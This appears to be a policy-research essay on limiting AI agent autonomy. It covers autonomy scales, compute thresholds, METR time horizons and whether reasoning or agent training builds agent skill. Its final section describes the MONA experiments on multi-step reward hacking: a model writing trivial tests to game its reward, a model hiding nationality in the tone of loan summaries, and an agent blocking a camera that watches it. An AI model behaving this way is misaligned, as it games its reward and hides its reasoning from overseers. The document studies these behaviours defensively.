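Bengio and colleagues (2025) call a system goal-directed if it breaks an a priori symmetry by preferring one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only learns the probabilities in its data has no such preference, but one that artificially gives double weight to one class does.

The classifier can be worked out exactly. Suppose that, for some kind of X-ray, the true probability of disease is p, and that training counts errors on diseased cases w times as heavily. The classifier's estimate q then minimises

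−w · p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q)

which gives q = wp / (wp + 1 − p). With equal weights, q equals p. With w = 2 and p = 0.5, q is 0.67. An outsider could detect the preference by collecting cases to which the classifier gives a 67% chance of disease and finding that only half the patients are ill.

This check works because the output is a probability. A reasoning model writes text, and there is no neutral answer to compare a paragraph of advice with. The developer could disclose its training objectives and the results of any experiments on the model's preferences, but there is no accepted way to reach a verdict from them. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) contrasts language-model agents with older agent programs that stored their beliefs, desires and intentions separately. An inspector could look up such a program's goal and the condition for giving up on it, but has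 to infer a language-model agent's goals from its behaviour.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) avoids the problem by defining agency through behaviour, much as Soares defines wanting. A tester could apply this definition by blocking the obvious route in half the tasks and recording how often the system finds another. But the result would mix disposition with skill, because a model that gives up might have no goal or might just be bad at finding another route.

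Whether a system is goal-directed also depends on what the inspector counts as part of it. A company could submit for inspection a predictor that has no preferences, and sell it inside a scaffold that supplies a goal.

### Scales, tiers and thresholds

Published scales of autonomy do not measure the same thing. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), autonomy runs from L0, a hard-coded task, to L5, full autonomy in all conditions. An agent at L3 can decide when to hand control back to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that could send email, run commands and manage files, but places them only at L2 because they could not reliably tell when a task was beyond them. A law that capped agents at L2 would therefore allow these agents and forbid more careful ones that know when to ask for help.

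*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines its five levels by the user's role. It shows how one example agent might handle the same request, a question about generative AI's economic impact in the United States, at each level. A developer can therefore choose any level without changing the model, so the level doesn't indicate how skilled the model is.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sorts autonomy into five grades, from a system that can do a single automated task to one that can do every task without oversight. It acknowledges that the field has no standard way to measure autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such schemes, adds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

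*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) suits the policy better because it rates an agent's capability separately from the autonomy an organisation allows it. It describes planning and action as still limited at the second of its five capability levels, with a significant jump at the third. A developer could promise to train agents no further than the second level and let customers decide how much autonomy to allow, but it would still need a test to back up that promise.

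A ban on only the most autonomous AI agents is easy to support and may restrict very little. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) describes a sliding scale on which people give up more control as a system becomes more autonomous, and it recommends against developing fully autonomous agents. Such agents are not yet in operation, according to *Defining AI Agents*, so a company could build a very capable coding agent without breaking the ban.

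Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who wants to keep AI from surpassing people in general, proposes that regulators consider autonomy together with generality and intelligence. Developers would have to register any system that is strong in two of the three and make a safety case for independent auditors to review. They would need approval before they start training a system strong in all three. A good general reasoner with weak autonomy would therefore need registration and a safety case, but not approval before training. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it perform many-step tasks, so a developer couldn't avoid that classification by shipping a model without tools. The scheme doesn't specify how much work still counts as "easily".

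The EU AI Act relies partly on training computation to classify general-purpose models. As Osogami explains, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This number is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is roughly 4 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold. But a proof writer and a coding agent built from the same pretrained model would have nearly the same total, so the threshold cannot separate them.

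The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, lists the capacity to operate autonomously and to plan over long horizons among the possible sources of systemic risk that companies should assess. It sets no limit on either and leaves companies to define their own risk tiers. It does not require companies to withhold autonomy, but a company that did so could report this as a way of reducing risk.

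### Four systems compared

Four examples show how far the criteria diverge:

- A proof model thinks for ten hours about a theorem, without tools, and returns one answer.
- A sandboxed reasoner runs code up to 200 times on an isolated computer while it works on a question.
- A search loop is an ordinary program that calls a model 5,000 times for variations on an algorithm, scores each one with a fixed test, and sends the best back for improvement. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that evolved faster methods of matrix multiplication, which is work of this kind.
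- A coding agent works on a company's live software for a day, taking 3,000 actions with full network access.

The table assumes limits of one hour on the time horizon and 100 actions without approval. It also assumes that the developer trained the coding agent on long projects, but trained the proof model and the search loop's model only on self-contained problems.

| Criterion | Proof model | Sandboxed reasoner | Search loop | Coding agent |
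|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon under one hour on agent tasks | Unknown until someone tests the model with tools | Unknown until someone tests it on longer projects | The loop does only one kind of job; its model needs a separate test | Fails |
| At most 100 actions without approval | Passes, with no actions | Fails if running code counts | Fails if calls to the model count | Fails |
| No tools that change the world | Passes | Passes while the isolation holds | Passes | Fails |
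| No training reward for long action sequences | Passes, if only the text affects the score | Fails if training included long runs of code | Passes | Fails |
| No goal-directedness | Disputed | Disputed | The program has a goal; its model may not | Fails |
| Not strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Passes, if it is hard to turn into an agent | Passes, if it is hard to turn into an agent | Passes, because it is narrow | Fails |

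Every criterion rules out the coding agent. None clearly rules out the proof model, though two require further evidence before allowing it. The criteria disagree mostly about the sandboxed reasoner and the search loop, which are also the systems a company following the policy would most want to build.

For the search loop, an auditor should look at what the program carries from one call to the next rather than at the number of calls. This is easy to check because the program is ordinary code. If each call receives only the three best algorithms so far and their scores, the model cannot carry a plan from call 40 to call 4,000. But if the program also passes along a notebook in which the model can write anything, the model can leave instructions for its later calls, and the search loop starts to work like an agent's scaffold.

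The sandboxed reasoner is harder to classify because two hundred runs of code can be separate calculations or one small software project in which each step depends on the last. A limit on the number of runs would restrict both equally. The developer could instead delete the sandbox's files after every few runs, which would prevent long projects but still allow calculations. This would slow some legitimate work, such as a simulation that builds on earlier results.

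### Which rules an inspector could enforce

Limits on tools and actions are enforceable now. Companies can log what their models do, and a regulator could require them to keep the logs, state how they count actions, and let auditors test how well the models are isolated. But these rules control only what a model is permitted to do. They would not stop a company from training a highly capable agent and keeping it under those limits, and they would be hard to apply to anyone who downloads a published model.

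Inspectors could also check compliance with training rules without new measurements, because the environments, reward code and data sources exist as files inside the company. They would need legal access to the files and enough expertise to notice when rewards for individual steps add up to a reward for a long-term outcome. These files are the best available evidence that a developer has kept a promise about training, but they cannot show that the resulting model is a weak agent, since it might have gained agent skills from pretraining or from training on hard proofs.

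Only a time-horizon test can show that, and it is partly ready. Testers can show that a model exceeds a one-hour limit by finding one scaffold with which it does so. To show that the model stays below the limit, they would have to know that no reasonable scaffold would take it past an hour, and there is no standard for how hard they must search for one. Dignum and Dignum go further and write that there are no agreed methods or benchmarks for assessing the autonomy of agentic systems.

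Two of the other proposals depend on measurements that do not exist. Osogami's rule for raising an action limit requires evidence about rare disasters that no practical number of trials can provide. A rule against goal-directedness would require a way to detect preferences in a model that writes text. Without one, a regulator would have to rely on the developer's account of what it had built.

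## Where agent skill comes from: reasoning training, agent training or pretraining

A developer who leaves out agent-specific training will end up with a weak agent only if agent skill comes mainly from that training. If reinforcement learning on proofs and programming exercises lengthens a model's time horizon by itself, the developer will get a capable agent anyway. If pretraining supplies most of the skill, the developer would have to change the pretraining data to keep the agent weak. The stages may also work together, so that reasoning training builds an ability that a little agent training then brings out.

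The public record doesn't directly show which kind of training produces agent skill. The leading companies expanded reasoning training and agent-specific training in the same months, often on the same models, and outsiders do not know how much they did of each. Suppose a company doubles both its reasoning problems and its agent tasks every six months, and its models' time horizon also doubles every six months. One analyst could credit all of the growth to the reasoning problems and another could credit it all to the agent tasks, and both explanations would fit the data perfectly. But if the company kept expanding reasoning training at the same rate and stopped expanding agent training for two years, the first analyst would expect a time horizon 16 times as long and the second would expect no change.

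### What time horizons show

METR publishes the best-known trend data. It estimates a model's time horizon by running the model on every task several times, fitting a curve to the successes and failures, and finding the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at around 50 minutes. They found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the estimates with more tasks. The doubling time was still 196 days over the whole period, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so the timing fits the idea that reasoning training lengthened time horizons, but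 it fits equally well with agent-specific training having done so.

The trend in these figures is least informative about the newest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. A model that solves nearly every task has no clear point at which it starts to fail, so its time horizon depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It also lists recent models without a published time horizon, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

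The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which companies also use to train agents. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay critical of the measure, points out that only about 14 tasks were between 1.5 and 3.5 hours long. Most of these were security puzzles and machine-learning jobs, and their descriptions are public, so a company could easily buy or generate similar tasks for training. If companies did so, part of the trend comes from agent training on near copies of the test, though nobody outside the companies knows how much.

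### How an attribution changes with its assumptions

To estimate how much reasoning and agent training contributed to the growth in time horizons, an analyst has to assume how fast time horizons would have grown without it. METR puts the time horizon of the first GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5 at 214 minutes, a 61-fold increase over the 877 days between their releases. Suppose that without reasoning or agent training the time horizon would have kept doubling every 196 days. It would have doubled about 4.5 times and grown 22-fold, and the new training would get credit for the remaining factor of 61/22, or about 2.8.

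On METR's older set of tasks, GPT-4 scored 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 scored 138, a 26-fold increase. With the same baseline, that leaves a gain of only about 15% from the new training, compared with a near-tripling on the newer tasks.

The baseline matters as much, because the 196-day figure comes from a period that includes reasoning models and so probably overstates how fast progress would have been without them. If the time horizon would otherwise have doubled every 240 days, the factor on the newer tasks rises from 2.8 to 4.9. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that affected its estimates, so the exact values will have shifted too. Even a reliable factor would combine the effects of reasoning training, agent-specific training and everything else that changed after GPT-4.

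### Do reasoning models follow their own trend?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress: METR's time horizons, a general index of many benchmarks, a mathematics index, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, used it to predict the results of later models, then moved the date forward and repeated this. It preferred the curve with the smallest error over the following six months.

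A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit almost as well on individual measures, so the data do not rule out a gradual speed-up that began before reasoning models.

Epoch AI warns that there is no sharp line between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Over the same few months, companies used more reinforcement learning, spent more computation on each answer, and had models write out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning can use agent tasks as well as mathematics problems, so the jump would look the same if training on agent tasks had caused it.

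Progress on WeirdML did not speed up after reasoning models arrived. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on this kind of work. That would mean training gains stay close to the tasks practised, as a developer withholding agent tasks would hope. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in its trend would be hard to detect.

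### What reasoning training did for o1

Reasoning training clearly improves reasoning. Almost a year after o1 appeared, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about nine times as much pretraining computation to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The researchers based this estimate on a curve they fitted to relate pretraining computation to GPQA Diamond scores.

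Such an estimate depends heavily on the slope of the curve. If ten times the computation triples the odds of a right answer, then a model that improves from 50% to 75%, which triples its odds, has made a gain worth ten times the computation. If ten times the computation only doubles the odds, the same gain is worth 38 times the computation. Epoch AI had few models to fit the curve to, and its estimates for other models and benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100 times.

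Part of the gain also came from letting the model think for longer. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking and found that training and thinking time contributed about equally. If that held for o1, training and longer thinking would each account for a factor of about three.

GPQA requires no tools or actions, so the estimate cannot show whether o1 became a better agent. It does show that a developer benefits from keeping reasoning training. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models it studied probably took less than 20% more training computation than their predecessors.

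### Data supply and a one-time expansion

Time horizons might also have grown because companies supplied more training data on the kinds of work in the tests. In this explanation, the time a person needs for a task is a rough count of its separate subtasks. If a model cannot do 2% of the subtasks that come up in software work, the probability that it can do every part of a task with n subtasks is 0.98^n, which falls to 50% at about 34 subtasks. If more training data cuts the 2% to 1%, the 50% point moves to about 69. The time horizon doubles whenever the share of subtasks the model cannot do halves, so a steadily growing supply of relevant examples could produce steady doubling.

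One of METR's observations supports this. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and if every run had been an independent coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have gone the same way every time. GPT-5's failures therefore came mostly from particular things it could not do rather than from random slips.

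If agent skill depends mainly on the supply of relevant training examples, practice on mathematics should do little for a model's ability to run a software project, and withholding agent tasks should limit that ability. But pretraining text contains relevant examples too, such as tutorials and programmers' discussions of failed repairs. Data supply also doesn't easily explain why a model can do better with a longer chain of thought when it has seen no new examples.

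Another possibility is that the speed-up came from a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning. A company that spends 1% of its training budget on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold by raising the whole budget 9%. A company that already spends half would need a budget 5.5 times as large. Time horizons would therefore grow unusually fast for a few years and then slow down. This could explain why growth sped up around 2024, regardless of which tasks the reinforcement learning used. If so, the recent doubling time would be a poor forecast for either reasoning or agent training. METR's tests cannot yet confirm a slowdown, because they become unreliable in the range where it might appear.

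### DeepSeek-R1 as a natural experiment

Early in 2025, DeepSeek came close to running the needed experiment by accident. It built R1 from the same pretrained model as an ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, adding reasoning training but little practice as an agent. DeepSeek published both models, so METR could test them. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) found that V3 performed about as well on autonomous tasks as the older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

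According to METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), R1 had a time horizon of slightly over 35 minutes, compared with slightly under 33 for V3. R1 outscored V3 by 30 and 38 percentage points on two benchmarks of self-contained programming problems, but by only 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, where a model repairs real software projects, and 3 on a test of code editing. The improvement was smaller on tasks less like the problems R1 had trained on.

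Two of those results may understate what reasoning training did. As Epoch AI pointed out, DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier reasoning model, so V3 had already gained something from reasoning training. METR found a much larger gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, than between V3 and R1. OpenAI has not said how much agent practice o1-preview had, so that gap could come from reasoning training or agent training.

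R1's failures are the more serious problem. It sometimes invented the result of a command it had never run. It returned no command, or several at once, when the scaffold needed exactly one. It also kept trying to debug broken code when it would have done better to start again. R1 didn't yet support tool calls directly, so METR's testers had to tell it to write its commands in marked blocks of text. They spent less than a week improving the scaffold and speculated that basic post-training for agency could improve the results significantly.

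Mistakes in the format of a command are easy to correct with a little training, but poor recovery from errors may be harder to fix. R1 therefore shows that reasoning training can greatly improve a model while leaving its measured time horizon almost unchanged, but not how much latent agent skill the model had. A developer who relied on the 35-minute result might find that a customer could get much more from the same model with a few days' work.

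### Reasoning without tool data at Yandex

A fairer comparison would give every model the same basic agent training before testing it. The Russian company Yandex did this while developing an open-weight model (Alice AI Team, 2026, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*). One version had trained on difficult reasoning problems but had seen no examples of tool use. The team gave it and a similar base model from Alibaba's Qwen family the same supervised fine-tuning on agent tasks, and the Yandex version did much worse on most agent benchmarks. When the team added transcripts of tool use during pretraining, the gap narrowed substantially, and the new version matched or beat Qwen on some tasks.

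The comparison with Qwen is weak evidence for the team's conclusion that reasoning alone is not enough for agents. The two models differed in size, architecture and pretraining data, and Qwen's developers may have included agent data. Comparing versions of the same model before and after the team added tool-use transcripts gives better evidence. But the team gave no scores for either comparison, and no sign that the versions had received the same total amount of training.

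Other results from the same report seem to support the opposite conclusion. The team tested the model before and after its final pretraining stage. After identical fine-tuning on agent tasks, the earlier version scored 31.0% on SWE-bench Verified and the later one 54.2%. Without fine-tuning, the share of problems from a 2026 mathematics competition that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 33.3% to 96.7%. The final stage contained tool-use transcripts as well as reasoning problems, so these results don't prove that reasoning training builds agent skill.

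The published results don't show how much of the 23-point gain on SWE-bench came from reasoning data and how much from tool-use transcripts. In a separate experiment, adding software-engineering data improved the team's software evaluation by only 3 points. If the two experiments are comparable, most of the 23-point gain came from something else, most likely reasoning data. But they may not be comparable, because the effect of tool-use transcripts could depend on how strong the model's reasoning already is.

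### Transfer between mathematics and agent tasks

Smaller experiments can control the training much more tightly. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, started from a small pretrained model with 4 billion parameters. One version received reinforcement learning only on mathematics problems. Two others received the same mathematics training plus practice at Sokoban, Sudoku and Minesweeper, with rewards for the final result in one version and for each move in the other. They then tested all the versions on tasks that none had practised. In ALFWorld, a model uses text commands to do chores in a simulated house, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. In WebShop, it has to buy a product that meets a description from a simulated online shop.

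| Training | Average of seven reasoning benchmarks | ALFWorld success | WebShop partial-credit score | WebShop complete success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 1.3% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Mathematics | 49.3% | 11.6% | 21.8% | 0.5% |
| Mathematics and games, result rewarded | 51.3% | 11.0% | 32.8% | 0.6% |
| Mathematics and games, each move rewarded | 52.8% | 16.1% | 42.0% | 1.3% |

Mathematics training made the model about nine times as likely to finish a chore in ALFWorld. In WebShop, the model learned to get closer to the right product but still almost never completed the purchase correctly. Adding games to the training raised the WebShop score much further, although the model had never practised shopping. Mathematics accounts for 70% of the best version's total gain over the untrained model on ALFWorld, but only 40% on the WebShop score. Yuan and colleagues did not train a version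 on games alone, so these shares depend on counting mathematics first.

Much of the ALFWorld gain from mathematics training may not have been agent skill. The untrained model scored 7% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would give 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Mathematics training raised that score to 35%, probably in part by teaching the model to finish its answer in the required form. ALFWorld also needs commands in a required form, so learning to do this would help there too. Better formatting may therefore make this small model's gain in agent skill look larger than it was, whereas R1's badly formatted commands may have hidden some of its agent skill.

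The opposite question is whether agent practice improves reasoning. If it does, withholding that practice makes a model a weaker reasoner. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model only on ALFWorld, then tested it on mathematics and science questions. Their method shows the model a situation from an expert's successful run and two possible actions, the one the expert took and the one the untrained model would have taken. The model reasons about both and gets a reward for choosing the expert's action.

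After this training, the model scored 53.4% on GPQA Diamond, up from 51.5%, a gain of about four of the benchmark's 198 questions. Training the model only to imitate the expert's actions lowered its score to 44.6%, a loss of about 14 questions. When the researchers followed imitation with ordinary reinforcement learning in ALFWorld, the model's score ended up close to its original level.

On this evidence, a developer who leaves out agent practice loses very little reasoning ability, and some kinds of agent practice do harm. In the only method that helped, however, the model judges a single action without carrying it out, which is much like answering a two-option question. Chai and Railton's argument that systems learn from the results of their own actions is about a different kind of training. Household chores are also a narrow source of experience, and months of varied software work might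 teach more.

Liu and colleagues' results before any training also show that reasoning helps agents unevenly. Letting the 8-billion-parameter model think before each action raised its success rate from 33% to 50% on chores in ALFWorld but lowered it from 18% to 16% on shopping tasks in WebShop.

None of these experiments used tasks that take a person hours. Even the harder office-style tasks that Yandex generated took a strong model only about 27 steps on average. The transfer studies show that reasoning training can lift a model from almost no agent skill to a little, and the Yandex results suggest that agent data adds more. These results don't show whether a much stronger reasoner could keep a week-long project on course, because planning and recovery from errors matter more as tasks get longer.

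### What pretraining contributes

Pretraining may matter even if it doesn't produce a usable agent by itself, because it affects how much a model learns later. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where they could control all the training data. They pretrained models of many sizes on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of chess reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. The better a model predicted human games after pretraining, the better it played after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models with more pretraining also improved faster during reinforcement learning. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained a language model with a billion parameters on mathematical text.

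If the pattern also holds for agent tasks, better pretraining makes a model easier to turn into an agent, even if the developer never trains it on such tasks. As pretraining improves, each generation would need less agent training to reach a given time horizon. Shen and colleagues did not test this, and a chess puzzle differs greatly from a long project. But the pattern is a reason not to treat an agent's skill as the sum of separate contributions from each training stage.

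Pretraining can also include agent training. Yandex put tool-use transcripts into its pretraining data, including some converted from ordinary text about multi-step work. The transcripts of office-style tasks came to 7 billion tokens, equal to about 0.04% of the 17.5 trillion tokens in the model's general pretraining. An auditor who examined only a company's reinforcement learning environments would miss these transcripts. A developer who wants to withhold agent training therefore has to filter pretraining data too, or at least state what it contains.

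### The experiment that would settle the matter

To find out where agent skill comes from, a company could train several versions of one model that differ only in their reinforcement learning. All would start from the same model, pretrained on data without agent transcripts. One version would get no reinforcement learning, one would train on reasoning problems, one on agent tasks, and one on both. Every version would then get the same short fine-tuning in how to issue commands, so that formatting mistakes would not distort the comparison of agent skill. Testers would measure each version's time horizon on new agent tasks and its accuracy on new reasoning problems.

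Suppose the results were as follows. These numbers are invented to show how to read such an experiment.

| | No agent tasks | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning problems | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Reasoning problems | 20 minutes | 120 minutes |

In this example, reasoning training doubles the time horizon of a model without agent practice and quadruples that of a model with it, so no single share of the 120 minutes can be attributed to reasoning training. The developer only needs to compare the 20 minutes it would get by following the policy with the 120 minutes it would get by training for both. The policy therefore withholds five-sixths of the time horizon. If the reasoning-only model had reached 100 minutes, the policy would withhold only a sixth.

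The experiment should repeat the reasoning-only version with four and sixteen times as many problems, because a company following the policy would keep adding reasoning training. If the model's time horizon stays near 20 minutes, the policy can probably keep working as reasoning improves. If it rises to 40 and then 80 minutes, withholding agent tasks only delays a capable agent. The company should also run separate versions with mathematics problems alone and with short programming exercises, because programming is closer to what software agents do.

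To measure the effect of pretraining, the company would repeat the four versions with a second pretrained model whose data do contain agent transcripts. It would also need to train each version several times, because results can vary between runs of the same recipe. If reasoning training and agent training each cost $1 million per run, the figure Epoch AI cited for R1's reinforcement learning, training all eight versions three times would cost about $24 million. The second pretraining run might cost about as much again. A leading AI company could afford this, though it would be a large sum for a university.

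The experiment would have to use models whose time horizons lie between a few minutes and a few hours, the range METR's tasks measure well. The most capable models of 2026 are already beyond that range, so a company would still have to judge whether the result applies to them. Shen and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem with chess and checked the pattern again in another domain. A company could run the experiment first on small models, then repeat only the most informative comparison on a large one, between reasoning training alone and both kinds of training together.

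## Training choices that keep agent skill weak

A developer that adopts the policy has to train its next model before anyone has run that experiment. It can try measures to keep agent skill weak at every stage, from choosing the pretraining text to removing skills from the finished model. Researchers have run controlled experiments on only two of these measures, step-by-step rewards and the use of tools. For the others, it has to rely on indirect results and its own reasoning.

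### Leaving agent transcripts out of pretraining data

An agent transcript records a series of commands and the computer's response to each. A model pretrained on transcripts learns to predict the next command from everything before it, which is what it later does in an agent scaffold. The developer can stop adding transcripts to its pretraining data and use a classifier to remove those already in its web text. The best evidence that this matters is Yandex's comparison of its model with and without transcripts, which Yandex reported without scores.

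A filter will miss some transcripts and delete a lot of useful text. Suppose 17.5 trillion tokens of web text, the size of Yandex's general pretraining data, contain 7 billion tokens of transcripts. A classifier that catches 99% of the transcript tokens still leaves 70 million. If it wrongly flags 1% of everything else, it deletes about 175 billion tokens of ordinary text, 25 times as much as the transcripts. Much of that text would be debugging sessions and command-line tutorials, which look most like transcripts. Losing it would probably do little harm to a model's mathematics and more to its programming.

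Even a perfect filter for agent transcripts would not remove descriptions of people planning projects and recovering from mistakes. And if Shen and colleagues' chess result carries over to agent tasks, a model pretrained well without those transcripts would need only a little agent training to catch up.

### Restricting reinforcement learning to self-contained problems

The statement of a self-contained problem includes everything the model needs. The model replies once, with a proof, a numerical answer or a short program, for example, and a checker scores the reply. Tasks in which an environment responds while the model is still working are not self-contained.

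Results from R1 and from the small models that Yuan and colleagues trained suggest that training on such problems adds only a little agent skill. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that leaving out agent practice weakens reasoning only slightly.

The restriction can weaken as the problems grow. A programming exercise might start as a 20-line function and become, two years later, a 30,000-line compiler that the model has to write in a single reply. Both are self-contained, but the second would teach the model to plan a large software project, even though it never issues a command. A developer could cap the length of programs and still let mathematics problems get harder without limit, though this would make the model somewhat worse at programming.

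### Capping turns and episode length

A developer who allows some tool use in training can end every attempt after a fixed number of calls, say ten. The model then never practises the later stages of a project, when it would have to notice that a decision made a hundred calls earlier was wrong.

Training on short attempts can still lengthen a model's time horizon by making each call more reliable. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each call. It finishes 90% of ten-call attempts and would finish 37% of hundred-call jobs. If training on ten-call attempts cuts the chance to 0.2%, the model finishes 98% of them and would finish 82% of the longer jobs, although it never practised one. The cap therefore still gives the model plenty of practice at avoiding mistakes, even though it withholds practice at recovering from those made many calls earlier.

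A developer could also get around its own cap on calls by starting each attempt from the files the previous one left behind. With a ten-call cap, ten such attempts amount to a hundred-call project. An auditor should therefore ask where each environment's starting files came from as well as how many calls it allows.

### Rewarding steps instead of outcomes

Another approach keeps jobs the same length but changes what the training rewards. A person or another model scores each step, so the model being trained is rewarded for how well it works and not just for the final result. Researchers call this process supervision.

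A model trained on step-by-step scores can still learn to pursue the final result. If training credits each action with all the rewards that follow it, the model learns steps that look good and also set up a high reward later. This risks reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines multi-step reward hacking as a strategy in which at least two steps are necessary for the high reward and none is enough alone. Its method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, stops later rewards from influencing earlier actions.

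In the table, sᵢ is the situation at step i, aᵢ is the action taken there, and r is the reward. E is the average over what might happen next, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A is the approval score, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the job.

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Training favours the action aᵢ that maximises | r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …], up to the last step | r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ) |
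| Source of foresight | The rewards that actually follow | The overseer's judgement |
| What the model gains from influencing | Every later situation and reward | The current situation and the two scores for this step |

In the 200-step job, ordinary training strengthens the habit of collecting spare passwords. Under MONA, the update for the collecting step depends only on that step's own score. If the overseer gives 0.2 to collecting passwords and 0.7 to reading the documentation, training favours reading the documentation, regardless of how the run ends. The overseer only has to see no good reason for collecting the passwords, and does not have to recognise it as part of a harmful plan.

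### The three MONA experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings designed to encourage multi-step reward hacking. In each comparison, both methods used the same scores and differed only in how they assigned credit across steps.

In the first setting, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model rated the tests for correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers prompted the model to be a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement during training.

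After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. It earned high rewards but did badly on tests it had not written. The MONA model earned lower rewards and wrote better programs. The researchers ran each method ten times.

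David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, later told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the rating model probably preferred thorough tests, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness, and that this was probably the main reason trivial tests did not appear under MONA. If the rater had scored trivial and thorough tests equally, MONA would not have pushed the model towards either. Lindner argued that the rater was realistic, because a human reviewer would also find ten identical tests odd.

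The second setting concerned hidden reasoning. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

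MONA reached roughly that limit in five runs, while ordinary training exceeded it. The ordinarily trained model almost never mentioned nationality, but it described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, then used that tone to make its decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's did not.

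In one run, researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. A developer therefore can't assume a model will reason openly just because no one has penalised it for doing so.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a 4×4 grid. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, but a camera ends the game as soon as it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both boxes.

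The researchers calculated the best strategy exactly for each possible training horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards count. MONA uses a horizon of one step, and with it the agent pushed in one box. With long horizons, the agent blocked the camera. They found the same contrast when they trained a neural network. They also started MONA training from a network that always blocked the camera, and it learned the intended behaviour about as quickly as a new network did.

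The two language-model settings had only two steps each, and the longer setting was a toy game. These experiments support the claim about incentives well, but they don't show how MONA would perform on a software project with thousands of steps.

### How the overseer decides what to approve

MONA's protection disappears if the approval score depends on what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan setting. They had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used the result as the summary's approval score. The model again learned to put nationality into the tone of the summary, because the fixed copy responded to that tone.

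The MONA paper ranks ways of producing approval by how much real or simulated outcomes affect that approval. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether the action would help them finish the job themselves. A less restrictive version, which the paper suggests will often be the right choice, has the overseer judge how useful the action would be if the model continued the task. Delegating the prediction to a more capable forecaster, such as a prediction market, is riskier, since traders might foresee that a plan will score well without caring that it does so by cheating. If the overseer waits for the real result and scores each action by it, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

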